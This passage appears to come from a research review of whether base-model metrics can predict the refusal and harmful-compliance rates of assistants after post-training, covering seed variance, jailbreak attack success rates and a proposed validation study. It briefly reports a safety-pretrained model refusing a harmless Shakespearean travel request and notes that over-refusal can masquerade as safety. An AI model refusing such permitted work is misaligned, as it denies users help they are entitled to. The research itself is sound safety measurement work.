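Reusing the same seed did not reproduce the same pattern. The team pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, so both reruns had the same initial weights and data order as the original. Small differences in how the processors carried out their calculations still made the weights diverge from the first training step. By the end, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

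After post-training, assistants built from the same base model correlated at 0.985. The correlation was 0.844 for assistants from separate pretraining runs with the same seed, and 0.814 for those from runs with different seeds on the same data. In two more runs, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order with an existing run had no detectable effect. Assistants with the same base model therefore agree so closely because they share a trained network. Publishing the data, code and seed does not let others recreate the same model. All these reruns used one recipe, so the size of the small increase in correlation from sharing a seed is uncertain.

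### Changing the safety data

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on the particular set of safety examples. For one recipe, they replaced all 110,800 examples with ones from other public sources, keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests the same. Across the same set of base models, sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.175 with the original examples and by 0.178 with the new ones.

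But the new examples greatly changed which prompts each model refused, and the attack success rate fell from 49% to 25% by WildGuard's labels. Assistants that shared a base model but had different safety data correlated at only 0.558. The team had predicted more than 0.811, the average for different runs with the same safety data. Nearly all the disagreement came from prompts in WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those the team had removed. On HarmBench prompts, the correlation was 0.821.

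The pretraining run therefore determines much of the pattern only when the post-training pipeline is fixed. It still had some effect across the two pipelines, since all 12 assistants with the new safety data matched their own base model better than any of the other 74, though sometimes by a tiny margin. This effect is too weak to predict which requests an assistant will refuse after someone else's safety training.

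### What chance can do to a comparison of single runs

In Chang and colleagues' data, a developer who compared two recipes by training one assistant on each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six assistants per recipe. The ranking was wrong 45% of the time, close to chance, when the recipes were less than one point apart, and almost never wrong when they were at least eight points apart.

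The expected error in a recipe's average depends on the number of base models (*n*<sub>B</sub>) and the number of post-training runs for each (*n*<sub>P</sub>):

standard error = √(*σ*<sub>B</sub>² / *n*<sub>B</sub> + *σ*<sub>P</sub>² / (*n*<sub>B</sub> × *n*<sub>P</sub>))

The standard deviation was 2.7 points between base models (*σ*<sub>B</sub>) and 2.1 points between post-training seeds (*σ*<sub>P</sub>). An estimate from one assistant therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points. Post-training the same base model four times reduces the error only to 2.9 points, because it doesn't reduce the error from variation between base models. Using three base models with one assistant each reduces it to 2.0 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 12 base models.

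If each score has an error of 3.4 points, two single assistants would have to differ by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. This is only a rough guide to other studies, which used different models and tests, some with floor effects. Several of the main findings are differences well above 10 points. Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining lowered the attack success rate by 15 to 16 points both before post-training and after mathematics training, and Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI lowered the misalignment rate by 22 points after post-training.

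Smaller differences, such as the 5-point rise Maini and colleagues found when they trained only on safe text, are harder to trust. The results of five models, each with an error of 3.4 points, would typically span about 8 points even if their data were equally good. Minder and colleagues' five 1.7-billion-parameter models differed by about that much under attack.

Some designs reduce the problem without many full runs. Li and colleagues' 4chan result is more convincing than a comparison of two models because they trained two seeds per mixture, and the models trained on each of the four toxic mixtures in their table ended up less toxic than those trained on the clean one. Lu and colleagues' branches shared almost all of their pretraining, which removes much of the variation between runs, but the effect might differ if the branches started from another run's checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues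 avoided this weakness by applying their intervention to all 25 of their runs.

Tice and colleagues defended single runs by citing stability across seeds. That stability may hold for average ability, as van der Wal and colleagues mostly found, but not for refusals or bias.

### Scores of the base models themselves

Chang and colleagues did not compare the base models' toxicity or attack success rates with those of the finished assistants, so it's unknown whether safety scores differ as much between base models trained on the same data, or whether the differences would carry over to the assistants. A score from the exact base model that a developer will post-train could in principle reflect what is particular to that run, but a small proxy model comes from a different run, which limits how well its score can predict the final rate.

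In the evidence they do report, measurements of each run's base model had almost no value for predicting what was distinctive about that run's refusals (0.014, with a 95% interval that included zero). The average score on ten ability tests was only slightly better at predicting how often the assistants complied overall. More capable base models tended to become assistants that complied less, but the correlation across the 75 base models was only −0.34, and one unusual recipe may have contributed to it.

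Some of the difference between runs can be measured inside the finished assistants. For 12 pairs of assistants from different runs, the team adjusted one model's activations along its own refusal direction so that its refusal signal on each prompt was as strong as the other model's. Assistants from different runs normally agree less than assistants with the same base model, and the adjustment closed about half of that gap. The experiment doesn't show whether any part of the signal can be measured before post-training, when the model has not yet learned to refuse.

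## What a predictive base-model metric would need

Researchers have tested whether measurements of base models predict ability after fine-tuning, but no one has run a comparable test for safety. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. They then checked which base-model measurements had correctly predicted which of any two versions would perform better after fine-tuning.

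### Predicting ability from 50 base models

The versions differed in their mix of training text, learning rate and training objective. Some learned to predict the next token, some learned to fill in short spans missing from a text, and others combined such tasks. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned them for commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

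The fifty models form 1,225 pairs. For each measurement, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model that scored better also did better after fine-tuning. Guessing would give 50%. The few-shot scores come from prompting the base model with worked examples. The classifier combines all five measurements, and its accuracy is for models it was not trained on.

| Measurement of the base model | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
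|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, next token | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Perplexity, missing spans | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Few-shot, with documents | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Few-shot, from memory | 44 | 45 | 47 |
| Classifier | 75 | 73 | 75 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and developers routinely track it during pretraining. In this study, the model with lower perplexity was the worse one after fine-tuning in about two out of three comparisons. One reason is that next-token perplexity penalizes models trained to fill in missing spans of text. At the highest learning rate, the span-filling model had higher perplexity than the next-token model (about 3.3 versus 2.6) but scored higher on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning (75.3 versus 70.9). Because 35 of the 50 models differ only in objective and learning rate, the study is less informative about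 choosing training data, which most of the safety experiments varied.

The classifier was little better than chance on the 20% of pairs with the most similar results and about 90% accurate on the 20% with the widest gaps. To be sure of including the best model, a developer would have had to keep the classifier's top seven or eight candidates. The classifier can therefore help a developer draw up a shortlist, but not choose between two good models.

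Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found perplexity far more predictive in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 public models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks. Among the base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings afterward at an average Kendall's tau of 0.78, which means about 89% of pairs were in the right order. Larger models usually both predict text better and learn tasks better, so perplexity can rank models well in a collection with such a wide range of sizes and still do worse than chance in another collection.

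No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for safety. Kaneko and colleagues ranked 28 masked language models by bias before and after fine-tuning, but those models predate chat assistants. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecasts a safety outcome before training, but it varies the fine-tuning data and keeps the starting model fixed. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised this to 44.85%, and the method predicted 52.10%. When the instructions included safety topics, the rate rose to 41.85%, and the method predicted 47.25%. Both predictions got the direction right, but a forecast of no change would have been closer (off by 4.1 and 1.1 points instead of 7.3 and 5.4).

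### What the two scores have to measure

The base score and the assistant's score should measure the same behavior, since mismatched tests can hide a real relation, as the word lists did in the bias studies. But matching the tests doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Zeng and colleagues' few-shot commonsense test used the same datasets as the test of the fine-tuned models, but predicted the result less well than the few-shot test with documents did.

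The base-model test also needs a format that base models can handle. In Maini and colleagues' test, the model continues harmful passages. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reused this test on models pretrained on text that included regular safety reflections. The rate of harmful continuations was 9.89% for the ordinary base model, 2.92% for the model with reflections and 1.01% for a variant. Maini and colleagues' standard model had scored 44%. A threshold such as "below 10%" is therefore hard to interpret unless one team tests every model with the same settings. A study of prediction could also give the passages to the post-trained assistants as plain text, so that the test is the same at both stages.

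Some behaviors barely exist before post-training. In four of the five model families that Gupta and colleagues tested, the base model followed misleading cues only 0.2% to 4% as often as its tuned version. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instruction tuning made four of five sizes of Qwen2.5 tilt more toward benevolent answers on survey questions. When every base model scores near zero, an output test can't rank them, so the developer has to measure something else.

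The final test also has to be sensitive enough to detect differences between models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied ordinary DPO to three models that already had safety training and tested each on three sets of harmful requests. In five of the nine cases, the rate of harmful answers was at or near zero. Even a perfect base metric would show almost no correlation with those results, because they barely vary. Harder requests and more samples per request make differences easier to detect. An assistant that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time will usually look safe in one sample, but it has a 47% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 64 samples.

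A study should also record how often the assistants refuse harmless requests, because a model that refuses nearly everything looks safe on a compliance test. According to *Beyond Safe Data*, Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

### What the metric has to beat

A safety score may only reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) checks for this by combining a set of ability benchmarks into one score per model, using the direction along which the models vary most, and correlating that score with the safety benchmark across models. It repeats the calculation with training compute in place of ability. The developer of a base metric can also test whether adding the metric to ability and size improves predictions for new models. Ability only weakly predicted later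 compliance among Chang and colleagues' base models, which are all the same size, so improving on its predictions would be easy there. It could be much harder in a collection as varied as Zhang and colleagues'.

A base metric can also seem predictive when it only reflects which developer made the model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared scores on a standard benchmark with social bias in 24 reward models, which judge answers during post-training. Benchmark scores appeared to track racial and religious bias, but the correlations fell to −0.06 and −0.01 when the study compared models only with others from the same family. A base metric tested on a few Llama, Qwen and Gemma models could likewise match later behavior only because models in the same family share data and post-training practices. It would then not help anyone choose between two candidates from the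 same developer.

A predictive metric needs stability as much as accuracy. In the 4chan experiments, the ranking of base models reversed slightly after SFT and strongly after DPO, and the synthetic persona changed results on dilemmas only with matching answers. The metric also has to give similar results across pretraining seeds, or it may reflect chance in a single run.

### How many models are enough

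Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a metric with no predictive value has a 1 in 24 chance (4.2%) of ranking them perfectly. It has a 4 in 24 chance (17%) of ranking them with at most one neighboring pair swapped, so a result that close is unremarkable. Testing several metrics makes a lucky result more likely. With ten independent metrics that have no predictive value, the chance that at least one ranks the four models perfectly is 1 − (23/24)<sup>10</sup>, or 35%.

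*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information, included too few models to test its prediction. That prediction, fixed in advance, ranked five models by the intensity of their safety training. The ranking's correlation with the measured gap was 0.10, but with five models it would have had to be about 0.90 to be significant. The interval around the correlation ran from −0.79 to 0.85, so the result neither supports nor refutes the prediction.

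The number of models needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*))² + 3

Here 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For *r* = 0.5, artanh *r* is 0.549 and *n* is 29. Detecting a correlation of 0.7 takes 14 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes 85. Even a study of 29 models would mainly show that a relation exists, because an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.73. The models also have to be independent, so three pretraining runs on each of ten datasets don't count as 30 tests of whether a metric can be used to choose between datasets.

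### The limit set by chance in training

No metric can correlate perfectly with the score of a single assistant, because part of that score comes from chance in training after the measurement. In the variance estimates from Chang and colleagues' 150 assistants, the data recipe accounted for 49%, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the share that a metric could in principle capture:

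- a metric that knows only the recipe: √0.49 = 0.70
- a metric that knows the exact base model: √(0.49 + 0.32) = 0.90

The table compares these limits with a cruder method, which uses one finished assistant's score to predict another's. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of *r* means that a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs are ranked correctly.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with one assistant | Pairs in the right order |
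|---|---|---|
| True average for the data recipe | 0.70 | 75% |
| One assistant from another run on the same data | 0.49 | 66% |
| True average for the base model | 0.90 | 86% |
| One assistant from the same base model | 0.81 | 80% |

A small proxy model comes from a different run, so it can reach at most 0.70 even if size makes no difference. Running all of post-training once and using the result to predict a second attempt gives only 0.81. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 would therefore be good for a base-model metric, and a study that required 0.95 would reject every metric.

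These limits are rough. The recipe's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%, which puts its limit between 0.35 and 0.84. With Chang and colleagues' second classifier, the two limits are 0.48 and 0.85. Datasets that differ more in safety would raise the first limit. Averaging over post-training runs would raise the second, from 0.90 to 0.95 with two runs per base model.

### A validation study

A study that met these requirements could run as follows.

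1. Choose 40 data recipes and pretrain two base models on each with different seeds. Most should vary ordinary web text, and the rest should include deliberate changes such as toxic posts, refusal dialogues or documents about AI.
2. Set aside 30 recipes, with both of their runs, as the test set. Use the other ten to develop the metrics. Splitting by recipe keeps two runs on the same data from landing on opposite sides.
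3. Score all 80 base models on every candidate metric, along with ability, perplexity and training compute.
4. Write down the predictions for the test set before post-training any of its models. Name one main metric and state what result would count as failure.
5. Put every base model through SFT, then continue from that point with DPO in one branch and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in another. Fine-tune the DPO models on harmless mathematics as a fourth condition. Repeat everything with two post-training seeds.
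6. Test all the resulting models on the same harmful and harmless requests, with many samples of each.
7. Repeat the SFT stage on the test set with different safety data, which nobody used in developing the metrics.

Steps 5 and 6 produce 640 models to test. Testing them all with as many prompts and samples as Chang and colleagues used would take 41 million responses, so a smaller set of prompts would be sensible.

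For each pipeline *j*, the analysis could fit

*Y*<sub>ij</sub> = *α*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub>*X*<sub>i</sub> + *γ*<sub>j</sub>*A*<sub>i</sub> + error

where *Y*<sub>ij</sub> is the compliance rate of the assistant from base model *i*, *X*<sub>i</sub> is the base metric and *A*<sub>i</sub> is the ability score. The developer fits the coefficients on the ten development recipes and applies them unchanged to the other 30. A useful metric makes the errors there smaller than ability alone does. If *β*<sub>j</sub> keeps its sign in every pipeline, the metric can rank models for an unknown user. If the sign flips between SFT and DPO, it can't, however strong each correlation is.

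The study should report how well the metric predicts both the final rate and the change from the base model. The final rate is easier to predict, but a developer who wants to measure alignability needs to predict the change. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* tested both kinds of prediction on mathematics problems in two small models. It used the agreement between separate reinforcement learning runs on the same base model to estimate how much of the variation any signal could explain. Signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the explainable variation in improvement.

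Researchers could avoid training any models by scoring the base models of the assistants that Chang and colleagues released, which come with a label for every prompt. With 25 recipes, the study could detect a correlation of about 0.54 or higher. But all the recipes use general web text, and the post-training pipeline stops after DPO.

### Output scores and probes

The candidates differ greatly in cost.

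| Metric | Work per base model | Evidence that it predicts later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Output score | A few thousand short continuations | Right order in some safety experiments, reversed in others |
| Probe | Activations for 32 to 1,000 labeled texts | Best for methods that use a linear direction; untested across many base models |
| Trial post-training | From 100 training steps to a pass over billions of tokens | Good for ability; untested for ranking base models by safety |

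Output scores are the obvious starting point because they are easy to collect, and any other metric should beat them. On Tice and colleagues' questions about AI behavior, output scores separated groups of models well but did no better than guessing among models with low base scores.

Probes take about as little compute but need access to activations, and the earlier evidence supports them mainly for steering and filtering. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) used 16 contrasting pairs of prompts to measure how strongly 14 models separated harmful from harmless prompts internally. The signal correlated with compliance at −0.546, with a 95% interval of about −0.84 to −0.02. Both measurements come from the same finished model, so the correlation doesn't show that a base model's signal predicts its behavior after post-training. The only two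 base models, both Llamas, had weak signals (0.69 and 0.48, against a passing mark of 3.5). If most base models score this low, the measure will find little difference between them.

### Short trials of post-training

A small trial of post-training can measure behaviors that the base model doesn't show yet, because the trial produces them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, because some models have already been trained on the task during pretraining. In Zhang and colleagues' larger test, this raised the average agreement between benchmark rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, so a model's rank on one task became a better predictor of its rank on others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, using reinforcement learning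 and no separate training set. Safety benchmarks agree with one another less than ability benchmarks do, so a trial on one kind of harm might not predict other kinds.

*No Second Run* (2026), a report on the 30-billion-parameter model 801-30B, gives the most detailed account of trials during a real pretraining run. The team gave 23 checkpoints a short round of SFT on mathematics, science, code and instruction following. During one stretch of pretraining, the base scores stayed near 61 while the scores after SFT rose from 65.34 to 66.83. During a later stretch, the base scores were flat again while the scores after SFT rose from 70.54 to 72.93. A team that watched only the base scores might have stopped the run or changed a recipe that was working.

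The checkpoints' rankings before and after SFT correlated at 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among 10 later ones. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the best base score ranked third after SFT, and the one in sixth place rose to first. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since the team ran SFT only once per checkpoint and used 22 benchmarks before SFT and 13 different ones after. The report leaves full post-training to a later release, so it doesn't show that the SFT trials predicted the finished model better than the base scores did.

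One pass through the trial data took 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the 11.8 trillion used in pretraining. The 23 trials used one or two passes each, for a total of 36 passes, or about 1.9% of the pretraining tokens. That is manageable for a developer with one large run, but the total becomes large for somebody comparing many candidates.

A trial can also measure how fast a model learns. *No Second Run* fits a line to the scores at several points during fine-tuning:

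*s*(*N*) = *b* + *k* log<sub>10</sub>(*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *N* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *N*<sub>0</sub> is the amount at the first measurement, *b* is the score at *N*<sub>0</sub>, and *k* is the gain from ten times as much data. Suppose model A has *b* = 50 and *k* = 5, and model B has *b* = 45 and *k* = 15. A scores higher at first, but it needs 100 times *N*<sub>0</sub> to reach a score of 60, while B needs only 10 times *N*<sub>0</sub>. For safety, *k* would directly measure alignability. Refusal rates can't exceed 100%, so the line would have to describe the log-odds of refusing instead of the percentage.

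Much shorter trials can work when the base model stays the same. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 14 features of a dataset and 10 features of the first 100 training steps, such as how fast the loss fell, to predict a fine-tuning run's final MMLU score. Its typical error on 370 new runs was 1.47 points. In an example with ten candidate runs, six of them failures, screening cut the compute from 30 to 18.7 GPU hours. But the predictor first had to be trained on hundreds of finished runs, nearly all on one model. A safety version would need a similar set of runs covering many base models, which the validation study would provide.

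A model's score after SFT may be a poor predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. In experiments that used over a million GPU hours, Kang and colleagues found that repeating the same SFT examples for more passes could raise the score after SFT and lower it after reinforcement learning. Two other measurements were better predictors: the loss on reasoning examples left out of SFT, and the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. The share of solved problems is useful because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. Using these measurements raised the explained share of variation by up to 0.5. A safety counterpart to the share of solved problems would be the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer in, say, 64 samples, which would also help with scores near the floor.

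A developer comparing base models would have to run a separate trial on each one. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, largely the same problems improved across separate runs on the same base model, but improvements on the two base models correlated at only 0.25. The trials should use the exact checkpoints under consideration, because pretraining runs also vary.
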